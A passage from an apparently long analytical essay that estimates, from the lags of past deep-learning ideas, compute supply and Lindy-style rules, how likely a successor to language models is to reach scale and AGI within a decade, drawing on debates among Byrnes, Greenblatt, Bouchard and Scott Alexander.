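A forecaster could reply that failed ideas don't matter, because L is the lag of the successor, and the successor is by definition an idea that scales. Similarly, a chemist estimating how long successful drugs take to reach pharmacies would leave out compounds that proved toxic in mice. On this view, the five successes are the right kind of case, and adding capsule networks answers a different question.

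The reply is correct for ideas that will never scale, but not for right ideas that scale slowly, because leaving those out makes the typical lag look too short. The two kinds look alike for a long time. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and right ideas have lags like the usual five. A right idea then has a 60 per cent chance of being unscaled after 12 years, and a wrong one is certain to be. Twelve years without scaling therefore lowers the chance that the idea is right only from 50 to about 38 per cent. After 29 years the same calculation gives zero, because no lag on the list exceeds 26 years. That result depends on the starting date chosen for backpropagation, since counting from Linnainmaa's thesis gives a lag of 42 years.

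A forecaster can drop an idea from the sample if there are good technical grounds for calling it wrong, but not just because it hasn't scaled yet. State-space models and LeCun's proposal have to stay in as censored cases, because both are young and people are still developing them.

A forecaster who leaves out wrong ideas also can't set the discovery time D to zero just because promising proposals exist, since all of them may be wrong. If a particular new proposal has a one-in-five chance of being right, and 40 per cent of right ideas scale within ten years, its chance of scaling in that time is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent. The forecaster can estimate the 40 per cent from successes alone, but needs a record of failed ideas to estimate the one in five.

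## Which past cases resemble a successor to language models

The five usual ideas took between three and 26 years to reach scale. A forecaster using those lags has to decide which of the ideas started out in conditions like those a successor will meet. That depends on whether computing power, training data or supporting techniques were missing when researchers first had the idea, whether the idea suited the chips of the time, whether it faced a strong incumbent, and whether it learned from human data or from experience.

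The answers below describe each idea at its start date, with Q-learning dated from Watkins's thesis.

| Test | Backpropagation, 1986 | Convolutional networks, 1989 | LSTMs, 1997 | Q-learning, 1989 | Transformers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute missing? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data missing? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Techniques missing? | Few | Few | Several | Several | Few |
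| Suited existing chips? | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Strong incumbent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned from | Labelled examples | Labelled examples | Transcripts and translations | Experience | Human text |
| Lag in years | 26 | 23 | 19 | 24 | 3 |

Some of these answers are close calls. The answer for backpropagation on missing techniques is "few" because Schmidhuber's team needed little besides a GPU to set its record in 2010. The answer for Q-learning on a strong incumbent is "no" because the earlier Atari programs were weak.

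Of the factors in the table, only compute and suitable chips separate the transformer, which had the one short lag, from the four cases with long lags. The transformer had a short lag despite a strong incumbent, and Q-learning, which didn't learn from human data, took about as long as the methods that did. Compute and chips have matching answers in every column, so the table can't show which mattered more. Because only one lag was short, anything else unique to the transformer would fit equally well, such as its inventors working for a rich company.

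The scores also rely on hindsight. In 1997 nobody knew how much computing power an LSTM would need to translate well. A successor's needs are also unknown, so its scores depend on the kind of successor a forecaster has in mind.

| Test | New design that still learns from text | Learner from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Compute missing? | No | Probably not |
| Data missing? | No | Perhaps, since it needs places to practise |
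| Techniques missing? | Few | Unknown |
| Suits existing chips? | Probably | Unknown |
| Strong incumbent? | Yes | Yes |
| Learns from | Human text | Its own actions |

A new design that still learns from text would resemble the transformer on every test, so the transformer's three years is a reasonable guide to how long it would take to reach scale. Sutton, Silver and Byrnes expect a successor that learns from experience, which has no close match among the five cases. It would resemble Q-learning in how it learns, and it would resemble the transformer if present data centres can run it. It would also face a stronger incumbent than any of the five did. Byrnes expects it to struggle for money and attention until it can do things that language models can't.

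### The argument for a short lag

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, and Byrnes both expect a successor to scale much faster than most of the five did. Their reasons differ, but together they make one argument:

1. Past ideas spent most of their lag waiting for computing power.
2. Enough computing power for a successor already exists.
3. The companies that control it would quickly give it to a promising idea.
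4. The idea would run well on present chips and software.
5. Little other work would remain.

Waiting for computing power explains most of the lag for convolutional networks. It explains much less of the lag for the transformer, the case Alexander uses, because the fastest growth took only 15 of the 65 months between the first transformer and ChatGPT.

Language models also began with spare capacity. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT came out, mostly for video games. Chip makers could shift production from other chips to GPUs, and vast amounts of text were already digital. Even so, five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. A successor may take less time because it could use data centres that are already built, rather than waiting for factories to supply them.

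### Computing power in 2026

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 12 to 16 million were probably running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, up from 100,000 two years earlier. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's stock should double roughly every nine months.

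An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that speed, OpenAI's chips could do the arithmetic of GPT-4's training in a little over three hours. Real runs fall well short of that speed, and no company can spread one run over every chip it uses. Even so, an idea that needs as much computing power as GPT-4 did would no longer have to wait for better hardware the way LSTMs did.

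Smaller runs have also become cheap. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the cost to fall to $30,000 within five years. That is about as much computation as training GPT-3 took, and perhaps roughly what a human brain does in a lifetime. Someone with a brain-inspired idea in 1997 could not have tested it at that scale. Another commenter asked why one lifetime is the right comparison, since evolution also shaped the brain and had far more data. Both were eventually willing to give some weight to each comparison.

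None of this computing power is idle, however, though its owners could switch it to another method. Epoch AI reports that supply is tight and that the hourly price of a GPU rose about 30 per cent in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one, or at most $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent. At that price, ten H100s cost up to $500,000 a year and 100,000 cost up to $5 billion. A small group can therefore afford to test an idea on a few chips, but anyone planning a large run has to compete with paying customers.

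The owners of AI compute also need income. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so few people would have to agree to a change of method. But these companies spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, more than double what they spent a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). All except Microsoft now spend more on these projects than their operations bring in.

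Alexander expects the leading laboratories to avoid new paradigms until language models stop improving with scale. He then predicts a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have. If he is right, an idea could reach scale within months of being needed but long after it was published. For example, if someone published the successor's key idea in 2026 and language models kept improving until 2034, the lag would be more than eight years, however many chips the laboratories had.

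### Chips and software tuned to transformers

Hooker's hardware lottery could also delay a successor, because chip makers now design for language models. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), cites Epoch's estimates that in the year to mid-2026 the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to serve language-model agents working with very long texts grew 4.6-fold. The larger figure also reflects memory, the links between chips and support for low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the capacity for agents but half of the peak speed.

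A successor with similar demands on memory would benefit from all of that growth. One that needed only raw arithmetic would get the 2.6-fold increase, which is still large. The figure for agents is also a calculation of what the hardware could do, and when Epoch checked it with the language model Kimi K3, one of the newest chips reached only about half the predicted output.

Software may matter more than chips at first, because a successor would start with a rough implementation. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Byrnes guesses that engineers can make a first rough implementation perhaps 20 times as efficient by fitting it to its hardware. He thinks a threefold gain may remain even after many months of this work. At one-twentieth of the efficiency, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would do the work of 85,000, slightly fewer than the company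 had at the end of 2023.

Poor software alone would therefore set a successor back by a few years of hardware growth. But a method that ran a thousand times slower on GPUs than it should would have the equivalent of only 1,700 chips. Byrnes expects researchers to fix the worst inefficiencies early, since nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months of tuning could make it far shorter.

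### Byrnes's case for very little work

Byrnes thinks a successor will hardly need these data centres. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues from the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, and the plan for the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people invented farming, science and computers, all with the same brain design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which language models lack and nobody has found.

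His estimates, made in June 2025, follow from this.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Compute to train a human-level system | A thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²² operations |
| Work from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| Total wait for the successor | "Probably 5 to 25 years" |

Ten H100s at peak speed would take 23 days to perform 2 × 10²² operations, which roughly agrees with his guess that a training run would take a couple of weeks. By contrast, *AI 2027*, which forecasts that language models will lead to superintelligence, puts the same step at millions of person-years of research.

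Byrnes also points to the five years between the first large language models in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023. In that time companies had to build huge data centres and train a large workforce in machine learning, parallel computing and hardware. He thinks a successor could reach scale faster because companies would not have to do this again.

He then asks what could slow the last step. He can't think of anything that would let the method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If researchers did get stuck, he expects them to find the missing tricks in about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

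Byrnes concedes that his scenario has few precedents. When a technology could earn enormous profits, people rarely overlook a possible breakthrough for many years and then make it suddenly. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new baseball bat shape from 2025. Among deep learning ideas, AlexNet comes closest to his scenario, because three people assembled it and it changed computer vision within about two years. But AlexNet only recognised objects in photographs, and it depended on 1.2 million labelled images and chips that thousands of engineers had developed.

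### Greenblatt's reply

In a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees that an AI system could greatly exceed the human brain, but he doesn't think a simple core means the system could be developed quickly. He writes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet such models still took many years of research and development.

Greenblatt expects the first version of a successor to be far less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. It would run on a large cluster and be better than people at some tasks before it matched them at others. He thinks someone with far more chips would train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

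He uses AlphaGo Zero to estimate roughly how much compute it takes to pass through the human range. He puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the median Go player and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above it. (A standard deviation measures how widely players differ in skill.) Each tenfold increase in compute raised the program's skill by two to four standard deviations, so he estimates that gaining the 5.5 standard deviations in between would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same 5.5 would take about 38,000 times as much compute (10^(5.5/1.2)).

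How long this takes depends on how many chips the method already uses when it first impresses people. The table compares three possibilities with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025, assuming training runs of equal length.

| H100s in use when first impressive | How many times more OpenAI had | Enough for a 300-fold increase? | Enough for a 38,000-fold increase? |
|---|---|---|---|
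| 10 | 170,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 17 | No | No |

If Byrnes is right that ten H100s will be enough, existing data centres could take the method through the whole range of human ability at once. If Greenblatt is right that it will first work on a very large cluster, its developers will soon run out of spare compute and have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. The transformer's history fits either view. It beat its rivals in 2017 after training on eight GPUs, but it couldn't do tasks nobody had trained it for until a training run 14,000 times as large.

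Greenblatt's other main point is that developers could get useful results earlier by mixing imitation into the new method. Byrnes answers that imitation would get in the way. When Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. A language model in training instead learns to produce Bob's words in the same context, and having that reflex would hinder Alice. Greenblatt replies that people do learn from one another, and that developers only need some way of using human data, whether or not the brain works like that.

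Evidence from Go supports both sides. Human games helped the 2016 version of AlphaGo and did no obvious harm to the later AlphaGo Master, but AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and still became stronger than both.

Another commenter questioned whether the core is a single idea. The brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each of which must have been useful by itself because evolution works step by step. A system with half of them might be an AGI that is very expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker. Someone else objected that a person copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answers that a system with important parts missing would not impress anyone, so his 0 to 30 person-years would not have begun. His estimate can still be right, but it leaves out the unknown number of years the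 earlier parts will take, which count towards the lag.

### How fast language models became efficient

In a 2026 post, Byrnes tries to support his view with evidence and describes a dispute between two schools of thought. One holds that a method soon gets close to the best efficiency that the data and hardware allow once people start using it. The other expects a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together reduce the compute needed by orders of magnitude. If the first school is right, a successor may be nearly as good as it can get soon after it first works.

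Most published estimates seem to favour the second school. In one of Epoch's estimates, the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which would cut it about 1,400-fold over seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that, apart from the transformer itself with the right settings, better learning algorithms have probably cut compute less than tenfold since 2018. He attributes a two- to threefold reduction to the mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold to five smaller changes combined, and about twofold to later tricks.

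He bases this mainly on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from changes whose efficiency gains grow with scale, especially the move from LSTMs to transformers. MIT FutureTech, Gundlach's research group, suggests in its summary that growth in compute may therefore account for much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress.

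As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model that Karpathy trained for $73. It matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier, so the cost fell about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests how much different factors might have contributed to this drop.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
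| Better fit between software and hardware | 2.5 times |
| Better training data | 8 times |
| All four multiplied | 600 times |

Byrnes chose these numbers to show that his account could fit the total, so they don't confirm it. If they are about right, better algorithms and software produced only a 12.5-fold saving in seven years. He expects the successor he describes to gain little from better data, because it would not rely on human text for its abilities. He also thinks its small training runs would let researchers try things much faster.

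The evidence for Byrnes's conclusion is weak, as he partly admits. He wrote the post quickly, says he is not remotely an expert on the subject, and doesn't consider analogies of this kind very strong. His count also begins after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, so it leaves out the previous 20 years of work on sequence models. It covers only efficiency, and he lists human feedback, reasoning and longer contexts separately. He agrees that these were important, and language models would be far less impressive without them. A successor could be close to its best efficiency early on and still need years of such additions.

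Other estimates differ widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives two estimates of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, 16-fold and about 60-fold a year. It forecasts a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Such a measure can include gains from better data, which Byrnes counts separately. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the large share of improvements that depend on scale as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress. This caution applies as much to Byrnes's tenfold figure as to the figures he criticises.

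### Places to practise

A system that learns from experience needs an environment to practise in. Programs that check proofs or run code give quick, clear results, so mathematics and programming are, like Go, easy to practise. Running a company is hard to practise because a decision may take months to pay off, and a simulation would have to include realistic customers, employees and competitors. If a successor to language models has to learn such work through practice, a lack of suitable environments could delay it, as a lack of photographs delayed convolutional networks.

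Byrnes expects training from a random start to adult human level to take a couple of weeks. A person needs about 20 years, so this would be roughly 500 times as fast. Many copies could split the learning and do it in parallel, but if they learn by talking to people, 500 copies would need 500 people.

His better answer is that a system that learns as efficiently as a person needs little practice at any one job. Someone who tries a new remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without a research project first. If a successor could do the same, the ordinary world would provide enough experience. Past systems that learned from experience, such as DQN, needed far more practice than a person does.

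### Help from AI

AI may also speed up the research. Alexander expects progress to get faster once AI systems can contribute to it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes agrees that language models will probably help people find the next paradigm, but he groups them with earlier research tools such as Google and the programming library PyTorch.

How much faster research could shorten a lag depends on what fills the lag:

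new lag = years of waiting + years of research ÷ speed-up

If AI had made research five times as fast, the lag for convolutional networks would have fallen only from 23 years to about 20.6, because a lack of compute and data accounted for about 20 of those years. The transformer took 35 months to reach GPT-3, and research took up at least the first 20. Cutting those 20 months to four would have reduced the lag to 19 months. If a successor has all the computing power it needs, research will make up most of its lag, and help from AI will shorten that lag by a much larger proportion than it would have in 1989.

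Direct measurements of such a speed-up are hard to find, and the closest substitute is a laboratory's estimate of its own progress, which Byrnes quotes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that his team had put the gain from better algorithms at about 1.68-fold a year in 2020, and he guessed that it was now about fourfold. If both figures are right, progress became about 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. But the second figure is a guess by the head of a company that sells AI, and it includes gains in hardware and running costs that the 2020 figure left out. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some of the same gains twice. More researchers and more money could also explain an increase.

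Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), an independent analysis, finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributes it to reasoning models. Those models came from a new way of training, so the acceleration doesn't show that AI assistance has made researchers faster.

Even a large speed-up might apply only to work on language models. A commenter on a post by Byrnes suggests that automated researchers could be superhuman at trying small changes and measuring the results, but little better than people at anything else. That kind of work has steeply diminishing returns, so it might never lead to a successor. Ruthenis, who also writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, considers the opposite possibility, that language models may become able to invent improvements outside deep learning if they keep getting better at conceptually new mathematics.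 Satariano and colleagues report that in May 2026 an AI system solved a mathematical problem that had stumped experts for 80 years. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a new learning method may show its value only after a large training run.

AI could help most by shortening the years an idea spends in papers that nobody tries out. A coding agent could reproduce hundreds of neglected methods on a few chips and compare each with a standard one. If the successor already works well on ten H100s, as Byrnes expects, this search would probably find it. But the search could easily miss a method whose advantage appears only at large scale.

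## Turning the lags into a probability and a date

People who know the same history and agree that language models won't become AGI can still make very different forecasts. In October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard wrote that a new paradigm was extremely unlikely to get from conception to a working AGI in seven years. Byrnes put the odds at about even in the same exchange, which is also the source of his distinction between the first and the final obscure paper.

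### Seven years or 73

Bouchard defined AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, needs no more examples than they do, and is at least as reliable, adaptable and creative. She offered two comparisons. She counted 41 years from backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet, which she dated to 2011, and 73 years from the first neural network proposals in 1943 to AlphaGo's win in 2016. She acknowledged that both might be poor comparisons.

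Byrnes replied that in 2018 language models amounted to a paper or two, and no AI system could pass an eighth-grade science test. By 2025 there were some 40,000 papers on them, and they could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who had predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd, so he thought seven years was a reasonable guess for the next paradigm too.

Bouchard replied that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years. Most people who expect them to become AGI soon think it will take another two to seven years, so even if those people are right, the total would be nine to 14 years. If language models will never become AGI, as Byrnes himself believes, they aren't evidence of how quickly a paradigm can do so.

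Her objection is sound, but it applies to her own examples too, since neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo was AGI. All three figures also depend on convenient start dates. She counts from a thesis that almost nobody read and from the beginning of a whole field, while he counts from a year after the transformer beat its rivals at translation.

Bouchard also looked at what the inventors of possible successors expect. Sutton published a research plan in 2022 and later gave a 25 per cent chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, though Bouchard wasn't sure whether he meant building it. LeCun expected his own plan to take at least a decade. Bouchard read both as goals more than forecasts, and thought the work would probably take longer. Byrnes pointed out that inventors can also be too pessimistic, as Wilbur Wright was when he thought powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he flew.

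Much of the dispute was about confidence. Bouchard had put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1 per cent, and Byrnes took her to mean that a new paradigm within seven years was just as unlikely. He said he wouldn't have bothered to reply if she had written "less than 20 per cent". She answered that she had never put a number on the chance of a new paradigm in that time.

One piece of her evidence is out of date. She argued that language models would fail a strict Turing test, in which judges question a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, because they could set puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. She wrote that people solve about 100 per cent of them and the best AI systems under 30 per cent. About two months later, ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test, reported 37.6 per cent for the best commercial model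 it had verified. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

The human figure was also less impressive than it sounds, because a typical person could score well below 100 per cent. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it. The gap Bouchard described in 2025 has closed, though she distrusts benchmarks as a measure of general intelligence, and the new scores don't show how long a different paradigm would take.

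In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes forecasts that the next paradigm will probably take 5 to 25 years from June 2025. Judging from where researchers are now, he doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, but he doesn't rule it out, since all of deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He also sees no reason to be confident that it will arrive before 2050. He reached these judgements without a formula, so nobody can check how much each consideration contributed.

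### The Lindy rule

Alexander does use a formula for the discovery time D. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that the longer a technology or an idea has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose a paradigm is t years old and will last T years in total before something equally important succeeds it. If the present is a random moment in its life, the fraction that has passed, t/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The successor arrives within y years if T is less than t + y, which is the same as saying that t/T is greater than t/(t + y). The chance of that is:

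1 − t/(t + y) = y/(y + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 3/12, or 25 per cent, chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 9/18, or 50 per cent, chance within nine. It also gives a 25 per cent chance that the wait will exceed 27 years and a 10 per cent chance that it will exceed 81.

The probability and the date depend on how much of current AI the successor has to replace. Astral Codex Ten lists the main discoveries behind language models, and the table applies the rule to four of them.

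| Last advance of the size needed | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

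Alexander uses the two middle rows. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He concludes that even people who insist on a new paradigm should see a 25 per cent chance that it will be invented within three to five years, which is about when many language model enthusiasts expect AGI.

### How far to trust the rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied the same reasoning to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* recounts that he gave the wall an even chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down after 20. But a second paper with the same main title, the physicist Carlton Caves's *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), shows that the usual derivation doesn't justify predictions like this one.

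The argument from a random moment works only while the age is unknown. About half the people in a large crowd are in the first half of their lives, but someone known to be 60 doesn't have an even chance of reaching 120. A forecaster who knows the age should start with what they already believed about lifetimes, rule out every lifetime shorter than that age, and keep the relative odds of the rest.

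Caves works out which prior beliefs would give Gott's rule. The probability of a total lifetime T has to fall in proportion to 1/T². The chance of lasting beyond age t is then proportional to 1/t, and the chance of lasting from t to t + y is:

(1/(t + y)) ÷ (1/t) = t/(t + y)

This is the Lindy rule again, expressed as the probability that no successor has arrived. A forecaster should use it only for something that lacks an identifiable time scale such as a normal lifespan. To illustrate this, Caves collected the ages of 24 pet dogs, six of which were over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

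Nobody knows the normal lifespan of an AI paradigm, so the rule is less absurd here than for dogs. Alexander makes a similar restriction in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, where he recommends Lindy's law as the default only "in conditions of true ignorance" and says that understanding the process is better. But forecasters aren't wholly ignorant, because they have his own list of past advances. If only the advances of 1967, 2010 and 2017 count, the average gap is 25 years. If such advances come at a steady average rate, the age of the last one makes no difference, and the chance of another within ten years is:

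1 − (24/25)¹⁰ = 34 per cent

If every advance on the list since 2010 counts, the average gap is less than five years and the chance is about 90 per cent. The Lindy rule's 53 per cent lies between these figures, but that doesn't make it more accurate than either.

A detail of wording matters as well. Alexander writes that a process will continue "on average" as long as it already has, but his numbers treat this as the median. (He gives the rise of AI, which he dates to seven years ago, a 22 per cent chance of ending within two more, and 2/9 is 22 per cent.) The average under his formula is infinite, because of the long tail. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a study of how long detectable signals from other civilisations might last, takes the average literally and derives a different power law. If the average remaining life equals the present age, the chance of a successor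 within y years is:

1 − (t/(t + y))²

For the transformer, this gives a 78 per cent chance of a successor within ten years and a median wait of less than four years. Both versions are called Lindy's law. Alexander admits he doesn't know what his assumed distribution would mean for AI.

The Lindy rule is also very optimistic about young paradigms. At age zero it gives a 100 per cent chance of a successor within any period, however short, and that chance falls only as years pass without one. Laplace's rule, an older way of estimating the chance of something that has never happened, has a milder form of the same problem. It gives a one-in-two chance of success in the first year, and after n years of failure, a chance of m/(m + n + 1) in the next m years. After nine years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is 10/20, or 50 per cent, almost the same as under the Lindy rule.

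Open Philanthropy considered using Laplace's rule to forecast when AGI will arrive and found severe problems with it. Its report replaces the rule with a family of rules in which the forecaster chooses the chance of success on the first trial and three other inputs. The first-trial chance greatly affects the result. If a forecaster in 2017 had started with a 1-in-25 chance for the first year instead of 1-in-2, and otherwise followed Laplace, the chance of success within ten years would now be 10/43, or 23 per cent.

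Alexander notes that the easiest discoveries come first, which should lengthen the wait for the next one, but that fields also attract more researchers over time. He thinks the two effects usually cancel out. Because the number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, he regards the Lindy rule as an upper limit on the wait. His own list offers little support for this so far, because nine years have passed since the transformer, compared with seven between modern deep learning and the transformer.

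But the nine-year figure may be wrong. In 2017 the transformer looked like a better translation system, and its importance became clear only later. A 2023 paper could be just as important without anyone knowing it yet, in which case D is already zero. The rule would miss such a paper because it estimates when researchers will publish the next great idea by counting from the last one they recognised.

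### Adding the lag

The Lindy rule covers only discovery, so a forecaster also has to account for the lag when estimating the chance that a successor will reach scale within ten years. The calculation below uses the transformer's age of nine years and the usual dates for the five cases.

With no lag at all, the chance is simply that of discovery within ten years, 10/19 or 53 per cent. With a lag of three years, someone has to publish the idea within seven years to leave enough time:

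7/(7 + 9) = 44 per cent

The five cases had lags of 3, 3, 19, 23 and 26 years. If each is equally likely to be the successor's lag, each of the short ones gives a chance of 43.75 per cent and each of the long ones gives zero, because an idea that nobody has published yet can't complete a 19-year lag within ten years:

(43.75 + 43.75 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 17.5 per cent

AlexNet ended both the 23-year lag and the 26-year lag. Counting it once leaves four cases, and dividing the same total by four gives 22 per cent.

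The answer is different if the key idea already exists, because discovery then takes no time. If someone publishes it today, the chance that it scales within ten years is 40 per cent, since two of the five lags are under ten years. If the idea is already ten years old and hasn't scaled, the two three-year lags are no longer possible. Only the 19-year lag, one of the remaining three, would end within the next ten years, so the chance is one in three. Both figures hold only if the idea is the right one.

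The same assumptions also give dates, counting from 2026.

| Assumption | Scaled within ten years | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet published, no lag | 53% | 2029 | 2035 |
| Not yet published, three-year lag | 44% | 2032 | 2038 |
| Not yet published, five cases | 17.5% | 2044 | 2054 |
| Not yet published, AlexNet counted once | 22% | 2038 | 2051 |
| Published in 2026, five cases | 40% | 2029 | 2045 |
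| Ten years old and unscaled, five cases | 33% | 2035 | 2039 |

Nobody knows which of these rows applies. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely that the right idea is ten years old or still undiscovered can average the two five-case figures, 33 and 17.5 per cent, to get about 25 per cent.

Over a ten-year window, the probability depends on how many of the lags are shorter than ten years, so most disputes about dating don't affect it. Backpropagation adds nothing to it whether its lag was 26 years or 42. Correcting Q-learning's lag from three years to 24 leaves the transformer as the only idea with a lag under ten years, and halves the probability from 17.5 to about 9 per cent. Allowing for ideas that still haven't scaled has the same effect, because it lowers the share with short lags from 40 to 20 per cent. Adding the four newer methods, with lags of two, five, seven and seven years,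 raises the probability to 24 per cent.

The calculation also treats discovery and lag as independent, which they may not be. An idea published in 2034 would have more computing power available than one published in 2027, so its lag might be shorter. This would hardly raise the ten-year probability, because an idea published in 2034 would have only two years left to reach scale.

### Fewer than five cases

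Five cases would be a small sample even if they were independent. Two of the five have short lags, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 5 to 85 per cent. Multiplying both ends by 43.75 per cent gives a range of about 2 to 37 per cent around the 17.5 per cent estimate. This range does not account for doubt about the Lindy rule.

Counting AlexNet once removes only the most obvious overlap among the cases. DQN, LSTMs and transformers also relied on GPUs, and the transformer reused many parts of earlier recurrent systems. One change, cheap GPUs, helped end all the long lags and made the short ones possible.

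Statisticians can express this overlap as an effective sample size. If every pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five cases provide only as much information as 5/3 independent cases, or fewer than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation.

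The lags are not independent, which widens the range but doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong. If the GPU was the common cause, a forecaster could argue that the long lags belong to a period that is over and that 44 per cent is the better estimate. That may be right, but the estimate then depends on an explanation of the lags, and only the transformer is left to support it.

### From scale to AGI

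All these figures give the chance that a successor will reach scale. A forecast of AGI also requires S, the time from scale to AGI, and no past case shows how long that is. Convolutional networks had become the standard method for image recognition by about 2014, and transformers had become the standard for language by 2019. Neither Bouchard nor Byrnes thinks that either has become AGI. The record therefore gives only minimum values of S, about 12 years for convolutional networks and seven for transformers, and these methods may never become AGI.

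Adding even a short S lowers the chances considerably.

| Years from scale to AGI | Chance within ten years, three-year lag | Chance within ten years, five cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 14% |
| 5 | 18% | 7% |
| 7 or more | 0% | 0% |

Byrnes would choose one of the first two rows. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says a single training run might take a system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. He also thinks superintelligence may arrive before its developers have released any product. Greenblatt expects a slower passage through the human range. Neither view has a precedent outside games, where AlphaGo Zero went from random play to surpassing the best human players in days.

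Bouchard and Byrnes were discussing the time from conception to AGI, which is L + S. Two of the five lags in the table are under seven years, and both leave four years for S. The five cases therefore put the chance of AGI within seven years of conception at 40 per cent multiplied by the chance that S is four years or less. That result would be below 0.1 per cent only if the chance of so short an S were under 0.25 per cent, and nothing in the history of deep learning could justify such confidence. The five cases don't support Byrnes's even odds either, because they allow at most 40 per cent. Even odds would follow only if short lags deserved more weight than the list gives them.

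Two further conditions separate these numbers from a probability of AGI. The Lindy rule, as Alexander applies it, predicts the next advance as large as the transformer, and that advance might not be the last one needed. If AGI requires two in succession, D has to cover both. The figures also apply only if AGI needs a successor at all. With p as the chance that language models are enough, the full forecast is:

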